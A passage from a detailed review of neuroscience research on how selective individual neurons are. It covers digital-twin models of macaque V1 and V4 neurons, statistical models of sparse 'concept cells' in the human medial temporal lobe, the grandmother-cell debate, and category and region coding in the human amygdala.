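| Baselines that differ between cells | Can produce high population sparseness with the same cells active for every image | Lehky and colleagues |

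## Macaque visual neurons tested on 75 images and on 1.2 million

Selectivity scores also depend on how many images an experimenter has time to show. A cell that responds to one photograph in ten thousand would have had an 80% chance of not responding to any of the 2,250 images in the experiment by Tang and colleagues. To get around this limit, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, fitted a predictive model to each neuron they recorded in macaque V1 and V4, then ran the models on about 1.2 million photographs. They could then score the same neurons on both their recorded responses to 75 test images and their predicted responses to the large set.

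### Digital twins

In neuroscience, a digital twin is a model that predicts one particular neuron's response to any image. To collect data for these models, Karantzas and colleagues showed monkeys 15 images in a row, for 120 milliseconds each, while the monkeys looked at a small red dot. Most images, between 7,500 and 15,000 per session, appeared only once, but the 75 test images appeared 20 to 50 times each. In the V4 sessions, each test image came in both greyscale and colour, for a total of 150. Only the repeated images give averages steady enough to measure a neuron's selectivity directly.

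Each twin has two parts. The first is the early or middle portion of a network already trained to classify photographs, and all neurons from the same brain area share it. It turns an image into a grid, with a list of numbers at each position that describes the edges, textures or shapes there. The second part is specific to one neuron. It learns which grid position matches the neuron's receptive field (the part of the visual field where stimuli affect the neuron), computes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and converts the sum into a firing rate. Training adjusts the weights until the predicted spike counts fit the recorded ones.

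The researchers kept a neuron only if its twin's predictions for test images held out of training correlated above 0.4 with the average recorded responses. That left 443 of 453 neurons in V1 but only 205 of 394 in V4. The threshold is lenient, since a correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variance. In the peer reviews published with *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer questioned the V4 results because so many V4 neurons were poorly modelled. The researchers replied that V4 tuning is more complex, that their models don't account for what surrounded or preceded each image, and that they analysed only the well-predicted neurons. This is a reasonable defence of the findings for those 205 neurons, but the other 189 might be tuned quite differently.

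The large set contained 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. At the maximum of 20,000 presentations a day, showing a monkey every photograph once would take 64 days, and showing each one twenty times would take three and a half years.

### Ranking neurons by skewness

Karantzas and colleagues measured selectivity by skewness, which is high when a few images produce much larger responses than the rest. They later repeated the analysis in mouse V1 and two neighbouring visual areas, LM and LI, with 100 test images and a large set of 200,000.

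| Area | Neurons recorded | Neurons kept | Correlation between recorded and predicted skewness | Pairs of neurons ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 453 | 443 | 0.54 | 68% |
| Macaque V4 | 394 | 205 | 0.66 | 73% |
| Mouse V1 | 598 | 561 | 0.83 | 81% |
| Mouse LM | 350 | 325 | 0.83 | 81% |
| Mouse LI | 126 | 113 | 0.80 | 80% |

The last column translates the correlation r into the chance that the two scores put a random pair of neurons in the same order. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, this chance is

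1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

and guessing would give 50%. Correlations like those in the macaque are good enough for comparing groups of neurons, for example to ask whether cells with a high baseline firing rate tend to be less selective. They are much less useful for a single neuron. Knowing its predicted skewness narrows the typical error in guessing its recorded skewness by only 16% in V1 and 25% in V4.

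Part of the mismatch probably comes from the small test set, not the twins. An on-off neuron that responds to one image in 500 has a skewness of about 22 on the large set. But there is an 86% chance that none of the 75 test images activates it, and then its recorded skewness reflects only noise. The two image sets also differed because the researchers masked the large set to the area around the receptive fields and equalised its contrast. Computing the twins' skewness on the same 75 images would show how much of the mismatch is model error. The mouse correlations suggest that a small test set need not be a serious problem, at least where few neurons are extremely selective.

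In both macaque areas, skewness varied continuously, with no gap between sparse and non-sparse neurons. Karantzas and colleagues called neurons with a skewness below 2.0 non-sparse, because an exponential distribution has a skewness of 2. When a reviewer asked whether 2 was a good threshold, they answered that they had chosen it for analytical convenience and that their main findings didn't depend on it. By this criterion, 315 of the 443 V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the 205 V4 neurons were non-sparse. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the neural code speak*, applied the same threshold to twins built from the same recordings and counted 343 of 438 in V1 and 166 of 205 in V4. Some V1 neurons were presumably classified differently in the two analyses, so the 71% figure reflects a convention as much as it reflects the cortex.

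Neurons with high baseline rates tended to have low skewness. A likely reason is that firing rates can't fall below zero, since adding a constant to every response wouldn't by itself change the skewness. Suppose the drive that images give a neuron follows a normal distribution, and the neuron's rate is its baseline plus this drive, or zero if the sum is negative. With a high baseline, the skewness is 0. With a baseline of zero, half the responses become zero and the skewness rises to 1.6. If the drive must also exceed a threshold of one standard deviation, the skewness is 4.1. The neuron's responses change from non-sparse to sparse even though its inputs are the same in all three cases.

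### Selectivity as a stable trait

The rankings would stay similar across different images if selectivity were partly a property of the neuron. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, tested this idea in 99 neurons from the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques. They used eight white silhouettes, including a camel, a lamp and a jeep, as well as sequences of shapes that gradually turned one silhouette into another, and copies at different sizes, positions and orientations. If selectivity depended only on how well each shape matched a neuron's preferred features, a neuron could be sharply tuned around the camel and broadly tuned around the lamp.

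Instead, neurons tended to be either sharply or broadly tuned across the different sets of stimuli. A neuron's sparseness S on the silhouettes correlated at 0.90 with its highest S on any of the gradual sequences, even after Zhivago and Arun removed the two silhouettes at the ends of that sequence. S on the silhouettes also correlated at 0.76 with S across sizes. In a separate test of 28 neurons, S on 80 silhouettes correlated at 0.68 with S on 480 natural textures. This is fairly strong evidence that a selectivity score depends on the neuron and not only on the chosen stimuli.

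Spontaneous firing accounts for some of the agreement. A high spontaneous rate lowers S on every stimulus set, making a neuron look consistently unselective. After Zhivago and Arun subtracted each neuron's spontaneous rate, the correlation of 0.90 fell to 0.78 and the correlation of 0.68 fell to 0.42. The agreement also depends on the measure. When they used the rank of the stimulus at which a neuron's response fell to half its maximum, the correlation between the silhouettes and the gradual sequences was only 0.47. An earlier study of rectangles that varied in curvature and proportions found no clear correlation. Zhivago and Arun suggest that changing the proportions altered the responses too little to reveal one.

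Some individual cells are exceptions too. *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations* describes an inhibitory V4 neuron that responded selectively to near-vertical bars but showed no systematic preference among more complex shapes.

We also can't infer what a neuron is selective for from a stable degree of selectivity. In *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes using deep learning* (2025), a modelled V4 neuron seemed to prefer flat shapes to solid ones. Its responses to both kinds of shape were between 0 and 0.10 on a normalised scale, whereas its responses to its preferred natural images, which were rich in texture, were 0.30 to 0.42. The apparent preference for flat shapes was a difference between weak responses and may not be genuine.

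### Excitation and suppression

Karantzas and colleagues also used the twins to search for the images that most reduce a neuron's firing. For the non-sparse neurons, they found the most and least activating photographs in the large set. They also generated artificial images at both extremes, starting from noise and changing it step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. Many neurons had two distinct features, one that excited them and one that pushed their firing below its rate for a grey screen. In V4, for example, one combination of contours, colours or textures might excite a neuron while a very different combination suppressed it.

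The images that suppressed a neuron tended to resemble one another. The researchers compared each neuron's ten least activating images with one another and with random images, using DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of image similarity. The ten were more similar to one another than to random images for all 168 non-sparse neurons in V4 and for 281 of the 315 in V1. The most activating images were about as similar to one another.

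A standard model of V1 simple cells predicts that the suppressing image is the preferred edge with its light and dark parts shifted. Simulated complex cells, which respond to an edge regardless of such shifts, had no coherent suppressing images. The real V1 neurons fitted neither model, because their suppressing images also differed from the exciting ones in orientation, scale and texture.

A list of top-activating images therefore shows only one end of such a neuron's tuning. To test how much the other end adds, Karantzas and colleagues measured how similar each of 200,000 images was to a neuron's most activating image and to its least activating image. In non-sparse V4 neurons, the two similarities together explained 23% of the variance in predicted responses, compared with 4% when random images replaced both reference images. Replacing either one alone also made the fit worse. In sparse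 neurons, only the most activating image mattered. Because 23% is a modest share, even both ends of the list describe a non-sparse neuron only roughly.

In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) showed people two images and asked which would produce the larger response in a modelled V4 neuron. People who had first seen only the images that produced the neuron's strongest responses did about as well as people who had seen none, while those who had also seen the images that produced its weakest responses did better. For units in an image classifier that sets negative values to zero, seeing only the strongest images helped as much as seeing both kinds. How much people miss by looking only at the strongest images therefore depends on whether a unit can signal anything by responding less.

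The suppressing feature is also hard to guess from the exciting one. Gondur and colleagues found that two V4 neurons with similar preferred images usually had different suppressing images. Motion, which still photographs can't show, is an exception. According to *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages*, exciting and suppressing features in V4 tend to lie along opposite directions of motion.

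Lad and colleagues tried to describe in words both the feature that excites each neuron and the one that suppresses it. A language model read descriptions of a neuron's 15 most or least activating images and wrote a summary, from which an image generator made new pictures. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best new picture, after adjustments to its position, size and angle, had a predicted response above the 95th percentile of natural images. Random photographs adjusted in the same way passed that threshold for 8.8%. Suppression was about as easy to describe in V4, where the predicted response to the best picture fell below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of non-sparse neurons, but it did so for only 56.6% in V1. This is a weak test of a description, because about 64,000 ImageNet images lie above the 95th percentile and one successful picture doesn't show how many of them fit the description.

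### Predicted and recorded responses

Nearly all of these results describe the twins' output, which could differ from the responses of real neurons. Karantzas and colleagues therefore checked the extreme images with separately trained models. For V1, they retrained the same kind of network from new random weights, and for V4, they trained a network with a different design from scratch. In both areas, the second model also predicted responses near the top of its range for the exciting images and near the bottom for the suppressing images. This agreement makes it unlikely that a quirk of one network explains the results, but both models were trained on the same recordings and could share errors that come from that data.

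In eight mice, a third type of model again produced coherent images that excite neurons and coherent images that suppress them. This shows that the pattern isn't limited to two monkeys or to one way of building a twin, though the mouse results also rely on predictions.

Recorded responses provide better evidence. The test image that a non-sparse neuron's twin ranked lowest tended to produce a recorded response below baseline. For sparse neurons, the twins identified the lowest image no better than chance, because these neurons barely respond to most images and have little room for suppression. In two other macaques, Gondur and colleagues used their own models to choose extreme images from 500,000 photographs, then showed them to the animals in the next session. For the typical V4 neuron, the response to the exciting images exceeded 98.5% of responses to random photographs, while the response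 to the suppressing images exceeded only 5.5%. The suppressing images also lowered firing below the response to a blank screen. Some of these recordings may have combined several cells.

A reviewer of the dual-feature study pointed out that the large set as a whole remains untested. Picking the highest of 1.2 million predictions also favours images whose responses the twin overestimates. Suppose predicted and real responses follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.4, the minimum for inclusion. The 15 highest predictions would average about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, but the neuron's real responses to those images would average only 1.8 (0.4 × 4.4). Tens of thousands of other images in the set would drive the neuron more strongly than that.

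Predictions can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of image. Madan, Xiao and Cao (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, found that models of inferotemporal neurons kept as little as 20% of their usual accuracy on images unlike their training set. The twins of V1 and V4 were trained mainly on ImageNet photographs, so most of the large set should resemble their training images. The risk is greater for the rare images that drive a sparse neuron strongly, because few of them will have appeared in training. Those images also affect the skewness score most.

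## Neurons in the human temporal lobe that seem to respond to one person

Some neurons in the human temporal lobe fire strongly in response to photographs of one celebrity and hardly at all to anything else they are tested with. They are the most famous candidates for units that represent a single thing. It is difficult to test whether they do, because a session with a patient lasts about half an hour, which is only long enough to show about a hundred pictures. The monkeys in the V1 and V4 experiments saw thousands of pictures.

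### Recordings from epilepsy patients

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, described neurons that seemed to respond to one person. They recorded from eight patients with severe epilepsy, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in the brain to locate the source of the seizures. Fine wires at the electrode tips picked up spikes from the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories of facts and events.

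In a screening session, the researchers showed a patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. They then held a test session with three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had triggered a response in at least one unit. A test session had about 89 pictures, covering only about 14 people or things, plus single pictures of some others.

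A unit counted as responding to a picture if it fired at least two spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and if the response exceeded the unit's mean baseline by five standard deviations. Of 993 units, 132 (13%) responded to at least one test picture, and these responded to 2.8% of the pictures on average. Only 343 of the 993 units were single cells. The rest were multi-units, in which the wires picked up several cells that the researchers couldn't tell apart.

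One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It responded very weakly or not at all to the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. It fired an average of 4.85 spikes in response to the photographs of her alone, compared with 0.02 in the interval before a picture appeared. Another unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not to other images of Catwoman.

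To test whether a unit responded to a particular person rather than to a chance set of pictures, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated how often a picture of that person evoked a larger response than some other picture. For the Aniston unit, it always did. A unit passed the test if this frequency was higher than the frequencies for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed: 38 responded to a person, 6 to a landmark, 5 to an animal and 2 to a food. Only 8 of the 132 units responded both to someone's picture and to the person's written name.

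Researchers now call these units concept cells. The 1960s term *grandmother cell* refers to a cell that stands for only one familiar person or thing. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim to have found such cells. Eight of their 51 units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. They also thought they had found effective pictures suspiciously quickly. If each cell responded to just one of 10,000 familiar things, 94 random pictures would include the right one for less than 1% of cells.

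*How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021) reports that the Aniston unit later turned out to respond to Lisa Kudrow as well, who starred with Aniston in the television series *Friends*. The response to Kudrow lowers the precision of the label "Jennifer Aniston", but it would fit the label "*Friends*".

### A first estimate of the response fraction

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated what fraction of all possible stimuli such a cell responds to, including stimuli not shown in the experiment. They called this fraction "sparseness" and treated each cell as either on or off.

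One cell gives very little information about this number. Suppose a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, and we considered every response fraction from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The true fraction then has a 95% chance of lying between 0.24% and 5.4%, or between 24 and 540 things out of 10,000. Waydo and colleagues narrowed the range by pooling 1,425 units from 11 patients, including those that hadn't responded to anything.

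Their average estimate of the response fraction was 0.54%. If a typical adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 objects, as they assumed, a cell with this response fraction would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The region has about a billion cells, so a typical picture would activate about five million. With a threshold of three standard deviations instead of five, the estimate rose to 1.2%.

Waydo and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound. An electrode in the hippocampus typically has over a hundred cells within range but picks up only a few, and counting the silent ones would lower the average. The pictures also showed things familiar to the patient, and familiar things may evoke more responses. Finally, the cells might track what a person has seen recently rather than represent objects, in which case each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things in memory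 at that moment.

A bigger problem is the assumption that all the cells share one response fraction. If that fraction were 0.54%, a typical session with 42 units and 88 pictures should have about 16 responsive units, but the real sessions had about 8. The number of pictures that evoked a response was 16, close to the predicted 18. Waydo and colleagues considered the overall agreement very good, given how much the sessions varied. But one would see this shortfall in responsive units, with about the right number of effective pictures, if a few cells produced a large share of the responses.

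### Two populations of cells

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this possibility on data from later screening sessions, which Mormann and colleagues had published in 2008. The data include 1,194 units from the hippocampus, each tested on about 97 pictures. Of these units, 1,019 responded to none of the pictures, 113 to exactly one, and 62 to two or more.

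The model starts from a cell with response fraction f. If the experimenter shows it n randomly chosen pictures, and its responses to them are independent, the probability that it responds to exactly k of them is

P(k) = C(n, k) f^k (1 − f)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures from n. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of k heads in n tosses of a biased coin.

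If all cells have the same f, the best estimate of f is the total number of responses divided by the number of unit-picture pairs. The hippocampal units gave 304 responses in about 116,000 pairs, which gives an estimate of 0.26%. Magyar and Collins compared the counts that this value predicts with the observed counts. The model fit very badly, scoring about 510 on their measure of misfit, where a good model should score about 4.

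They next added a group of cells that never respond to anything. This helped a lot, but the model still predicted too few units with exactly one response and too many with two. The final version replaces the silent group with one that responds very rarely. With w for the share of cells in the more responsive group,

P(k) = w C(n, k) f₁^k (1 − f₁)^(n − k) + (1 − w) C(n, k) f₂^k (1 − f₂)^(n − k)

In the hippocampus, about 7% of the cells respond to 2.6% of stimuli, and the other 93% respond to only 0.1%. Magyar and Collins call these groups the distributed and ultra-sparse populations. Their sizes come from the abstract; the detailed results give 6%, with an uncertainty of one percentage point, and 94%. The two-population model's misfit score for the hippocampus was 2.3, where a good model should score about 2.

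The expected counts below follow from the rounded parameters and 97 pictures.

| Pictures that drove the unit | Recorded units | One population | One active, one silent | Two active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 235 | 90 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 57 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 18 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 10 | 21 |

The table also shows how the model can detect cells that respond to one stimulus in a thousand, even though no cell was tested with that many. The units with two or more responses nearly all belong to the distributed group, so they determine its size and its response fraction. That group should therefore contribute only about 17 of the 113 units with exactly one response. The other 96 must come from the remaining 1,110 units, which account for about 108,000 unit-picture pairs. Dividing 96 by 108,000 gives 0.09%, close to the fitted 0.1%.

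### Responsive cells as a biased sample

Suppose a cell responds to one stimulus in a thousand, and an experimenter shows it 100 pictures. The chance that it responds to at least one is

1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

and the chance that it responds to exactly one is 9.1%. So of the cells of this kind that respond at all, 95% respond to exactly one picture. Each of them looks like a cell for one person. But if the experimenter could show it 10,000 pictures, it would respond to about ten.

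A cell in the distributed group has a 93% chance of responding to at least one of the 100 pictures. The two groups therefore contribute the following shares of all cells:

- distributed: 0.07 × 0.928 = 6.5%
- ultra-sparse: 0.93 × 0.095 = 8.9%

About 42% of all responsive cells thus belong to the distributed group, although the group contains only 7% of all cells. If it contains 6%, the other published estimate, its share of the responsive cells is 38%.

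Reporting only the responsive units makes the typical cell look too responsive, because any unit that responds to at least one of 100 pictures has a measured response fraction of at least 1%. The 175 responsive hippocampal units responded to 1.8% of the pictures on average, whereas the typical unit in the model responds to 0.1%. Using so few pictures also makes the responsive cells look too selective. Even among cells that respond to exactly one of 100 pictures, about 14% belong to the distributed group and would respond to about 260 of 10,000 pictures.

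Multi-units make the typical single cell look more responsive than it is. When Magyar and Collins assumed that two thirds of the units were pairs of cells, the response fraction of the ultra-sparse group fell to 0.06%. Undetected silent cells would lower it further, perhaps by a factor of ten.

The two groups may not be different kinds of cell. The pictures mostly showed celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and Magyar and Collins suggest that some cells that hardly responded to them might respond quite often to musical tunes. A response fraction of 0.1% therefore depends on both the cell and the subject area tested.

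### A continuous range of selectivity

The two-population model fitted the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex well, but it fitted the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex badly. Magyar (2015), in *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity*, therefore let the response fraction vary continuously from cell to cell. In this model, the share of cells with response fraction f is proportional to

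f^(u − 1) (1 − f)^(v − 1)

which is a beta distribution. For the hippocampus, the best values were u = 0.17 and v = 66. Since u is well below 1, most cells lie very close to zero, with a long tail of more responsive ones. The model fits all four regions acceptably, with two parameters instead of three, so the data give no strong reason to believe in two separate groups.

The large difference in selectivity between cells still holds. According to Magyar, the least selective 5% respond to more than 1% of stimuli. The response fraction of the typical cell is much less certain. With the parameters above, the average is 0.26% but the median is about 0.016%, about a sixth of the value for the ultra-sparse group. If many units are pairs of cells, the median for a single cell drops by roughly another factor of ten. Such low values are hard to tell apart in experiments with 97 pictures, because nearly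 all of these cells appear as units with no response.

The models agree better about the cells that did respond. For a unit that responded to exactly one of 97 pictures, the continuous model gives an expected response fraction of

(u + 1) / (u + v + 97) = 0.7%

or about 70 pictures out of 10,000. The corresponding average in the two-population model is about 45. Neither number supports the idea that these cells respond to one thing only.

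### Background firing and the Treves-Rolls ratio

These response fractions seem to conflict with published values of the Treves-Rolls ratio a, which equals the response fraction for an on-off cell. One set of cells in the macaque hippocampus had an average a of 0.34. Magyar and Collins argue that such a high value can be misleading, because weak background firing can dominate the ratio.

Suppose a cell fires at 10 spikes per second for one picture in a thousand. For the others it fires weakly, at rates that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A threshold between the two levels gives a response fraction of about 0.1%. The ratio a is 0.49, and it would be 0.50 with the background firing alone, so the cell's one strong preference barely changes it.

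The objection is right for this cell but not for every concept cell. The strong responses have little effect on the value of a only if the response fraction, multiplied by the square of the ratio between strong and background firing, is small. In the example, that product is 0.1. If the strong response were 200 times the background, as it roughly is for the Aniston unit, the product would be 40 and a would fall to about 0.03. So a high value of a is ambiguous mainly for cells with a substantial background rate.

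### Different pictures of the same person

The early studies presented each picture only six times, too few to tell whether a cell responds equally to all pictures of a person or prefers some of them. In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) raised the number to 30. They recorded from six patients and represented each person with five stimuli: three pictures, the written name and the name spoken by a computer. Of 450 units, 35 responded to at least one stimulus.

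A unit that responded to one picture of a person had a 78% probability of responding to another picture of the same person. This is a rough estimate of its sensitivity to pictures, but only for people it was already known to respond to. Units responded to names less often. Among the 47 cases in which a unit responded to a person, it responded to the written name in 38% and to the spoken name in 45%.

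The responses were nearly all-or-none. When two pictures of the same person both drove a unit, response strength differed significantly in only 20% of cases. A decoder that used the spike count from a single presentation could tell the effective pictures apart for only 7 of the 35 units. These results support treating responses as binary, as the models above do, although some units had considerable background firing. The firing rate of one unit that responded to the actor Jackie Chan rose from about 3.7 to 14.2 spikes per second, and its value of a would mostly reflect the background.

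Precision is much harder to judge from this experiment. Each session included only three to five people or things, and 7 of the 35 units still responded to more than one of them. We can't extend that proportion to people chosen at random, because the researchers used pictures that had made at least one unit respond in an earlier session.

Some of the additional responses are to related people. Rey and colleagues cite earlier work in which a unit that responded to one person had about a 4% chance of responding to a close associate, such as Hillary Clinton for Bill Clinton, and less than a 1% chance of responding to an unrelated person. If 50 out of 10,000 pictures show close associates of the first person, a 4% chance would give about two responses. The remaining pictures would give about ten more, even at a rate of 0.1%. Most of the pictures the cell responds to would then have no obvious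 connection with the first person.

### The grandmother cell dispute

In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells* (2017), the psychologist Bowers defends the idea that some cells stand for one familiar person, object or word. On his account, such a cell may also respond more weakly to similar things, and recognition occurs when its firing passes a threshold. He is concerned with what a cell codes for, which may be narrower than the range of things it responds to.

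In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland reply to an earlier defence by Bowers. They object that he never defines "codes for", and that nobody can prove a cell responds to only one thing without testing it on every possible thing. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland point out that the estimate counts distinct things. If a cell responds to 0.2% of them and stands for only one, there can be at most 500 things to represent, which is far too few.

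This argument is weaker for the typical cell if the continuous model is right, since a median response fraction of 0.016% would allow about 6,000 things. But it still applies to the celebrity cells, because cells that respond to a short list of pictures tend to have higher response fractions.

There is another way to reconcile a cell that stands for one thing with several responses. A picture of Aniston can bring to mind a series, an episode or another actor, and a cell might stand for one of those. Magyar and Collins express this as

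response fraction = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total number of concepts

With a million concepts and a response fraction of 0.06%, the number of concepts a cell stands for multiplied by the number active at a time is 600. A cell could stand for 600 concepts with one active at a time, or for one concept with 600 active at a time, and the response fraction would be the same.

Magyar and Collins think that even their low response fractions are much too high for the simplest version of the grandmother-cell hypothesis, with one concept per cell and one concept active at a time. But in an earlier paper, *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin applied a two-population analysis to the 2005 data and found them in strong agreement with the hypothesis. That conclusion relied on a correction for undetected silent cells, which they thought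 might outnumber the reported ones 30 to 1.

Plaut and McClelland also ask how anyone could specify the set of things a cell stands for. A grandmother is an easy case because she is one person, seen many times. But Bowers eats a particular piece of toast only once, so he can't already have a cell for it. He could have a cell for toast in general, but toast varies in its bread, browning and toppings, and some of those differences matter to the person eating it. However many kinds of toast get their own cells, some useful distinction remains that one cell can't make. If every remembered piece of toast gets its own cell instead, recognising a new piece requires many of those cells together, so the representation is no longer confined to one cell.

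Bowers answers that his theory covers only familiar categories. On this theory, McClelland needs a cell for one particular tulip on his table only if he can tell it from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and cells at earlier stages of vision can represent this flower's details. This is a good answer to the objection that the brain would run out of cells, but it doesn't provide a rule for deciding which categories have their own cell, so almost any set of responses could count as one category after the fact.

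Bowers's claim that a cell responds most strongly to its own category is easier to test. Rey and colleagues looked at units from an earlier experiment that responded to more than one picture, and compared their responses to pairs of those pictures showing different people. The strength of the response differed significantly in only 14% of the pairs, no more often than for two pictures of the same person. These units usually did not respond clearly more strongly to one person than to the others. The result counts against grandmother cells in the medial temporal lobe, but less directly against Bowers's theory, which mainly concerns the recognition of faces, words and objects in visual cortex.

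## Counting the object categories a neuron responds to

If each picture appears only once, a patient can see about 500 pictures in a session instead of about a hundred. Researchers who use this design usually group the pictures into categories, such as dogs or tools, and count the categories each neuron responds to. The count depends on how the researchers chose and divided the pictures as well as on how selective the neuron is, so a count of 1 may not show that a neuron is specialized, and a count of 20 may not rule it out.

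In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) recorded from the amygdala and hippocampus of 15 epilepsy patients. The patients saw 500 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 50 categories, and pressed a button whenever a picture was identical to the one before. Of 1,204 neurons, the researchers kept the 874 that fired more than 0.15 spikes per second on average, and classified 121 of these (14%) as category-selective. Thirty-nine were *single-category neurons* and the other 82 were *multiple-category neurons*, which responded to an average of 5.37 categories (standard deviation 4.21). Because every multiple-category neuron responds to at least two categories, a standard deviation this large means that a few neurons responding to many categories must be raising the average.

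### The two-step rule

Cao and colleagues measured a neuron's response to a picture as its firing rate between 250 and 1,250 milliseconds after the picture appeared. They tested each neuron with an analysis of variance, which compares how much the average response differs between categories with how much responses vary among the ten pictures within a category. A neuron passed if chance alone would produce differences that large less than 5% of the time. For neurons that passed, the category count was the number of categories whose average response was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the neuron's baseline firing rate, measured in the half second before the pictures appeared.

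Requiring a minimum firing rate affects the result because it excludes very selective neurons. A unit like the one that responded to pictures of Jennifer Aniston would fire about five spikes for each picture it responds to. In a 15-minute session with ten such pictures, it would average less than 0.1 spikes per second and drop out of the analysis.

The analysis of variance is also more likely to detect neurons that respond to several categories than neurons that respond to one. Suppose a neuron's response to its preferred pictures is higher than its response to the others by one standard deviation of the variation within a category. It has about a 23% chance of passing the test if it prefers one category out of 50, and more than a 99% chance if it prefers ten. Single-category neurons are therefore probably more common than 39 in 874. However, about 5% of neurons with no preference pass by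 chance, so up to about 40 of the 121 could be false positives.

In the second step, the choice of reference level matters most. Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 2 spikes per second with a standard deviation of 0.4, which puts the threshold at 2.6. If dogs raise its rate to 4 and every other category raises it to 2.7, the neuron counts as responding to all 50 categories, even though only dogs stand out.

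In a companion study of faces, *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a different reference level. They showed patients ten photographs of each of 50 celebrities, and counted a neuron as responding to a celebrity if its response to that person was at least two standard deviations above its mean response to all 50. By that rule, the neuron in the example would count as responding only to dogs. Of 1,577 neurons, 155 were identity-selective, 53 of them for one person and 102 for several. Those selective for several people responded to 2.48 on average, compared with 5.37 categories in the object study.

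Much of this difference could come from the rule. If a neuron responds equally to a share p of the celebrities and not at all to the rest, those responses are √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations above its mean. This equals 2 when p is 20%, so no neuron can have more than ten of the 50 celebrities on its list, and a neuron that responds equally to 11 and not at all to the other 39 has none.

The average of 2.48 is also close to what the rule gives for ordinary neurons. If a neuron's responses to the 50 people follow a normal distribution, each person has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the expected average among neurons with at least two people above it is about 2.4. Exponentially distributed responses would give about 3. So the average is weak evidence of how many people a neuron represents. The split between the two classes is more informative, because a normal distribution would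 produce slightly more single-identity than multiple-identity neurons, while the recordings contained about half as many single-identity as multiple-identity neurons.

### Regions of visual feature space

Cao and colleagues propose that many of the neurons in the object study respond to whatever falls within one region of a space of visual features, rather than to categories as such. They call this *region-based coding*. The region is like a receptive field, but in a map of what things look like.

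To build the map, they ran the 500 pictures through ResNet, an image-recognition network, and took the activations of its last convolutional layer. They then used t-SNE to arrange the pictures on a plane so that those with similar activations lay close together. The map used no information from the neurons. Pictures of the same category mostly formed clusters, with natural objects towards one side and artificial ones towards the other.

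For each neuron, the researchers placed its response to every picture at that picture's position on the map and smoothed the result. They shuffled the picture labels 1,000 times to find places where the real response was higher than chance at the 1% level. A neuron counted as region-coding if these places formed a patch larger than 2.5% of the occupied part of the map.

By this test, 89 of the 874 neurons (10%) were region-coding. Their regions covered between 1.75% and 9.64% of the map and contained on average 21.5 pictures from 5.45 categories. Only 3.2% of neurons showed *axis coding*, in which responses follow a linear combination of the network's features. This is less than the 5% expected by chance. Axis coding is common in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys.

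Of the 82 neurons that responded to multiple categories, 45 (55%) responded to categories that lay together in one region. This is far more than chance would produce. If each category has about six neighbours on the map, two categories picked at random are neighbours 6/49, or 12%, of the time. But the other 37 neurons responded to categories in separate places, which a single region can't explain.

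The test can also miss neurons that respond to a single category, because one category out of 50 takes up about 2% of an evenly filled map, which is below the minimum size for a region. This may partly explain why 65 of the 121 category-selective neurons weren't among the 89 region-coding ones. If the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, as the researchers assumed in their comparison with chance, nearly half of the 89 could be false positives.

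The best evidence that neurons code for regions rather than categories comes from responses that fit a region but not a category. Of the region-coding neurons, 33 were not category-selective, and some responded to similar-looking pictures from several categories but not to all the pictures in any one category. The network also placed one picture labelled "apple", which showed an indoor scene, among indoor scenes labelled "chair". A neuron that responded to the chair pictures also responded to this one, but not to other pictures of apples.

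The apple picture is a good illustration but weak evidence, because it is one picture and one neuron. Photographs of rooms also often contain chairs whatever their label, so a neuron for chairs might respond to this one too. The label would then describe the picture poorly, and the example would not help much in determining whether the neuron responds to visual features or to a concept.

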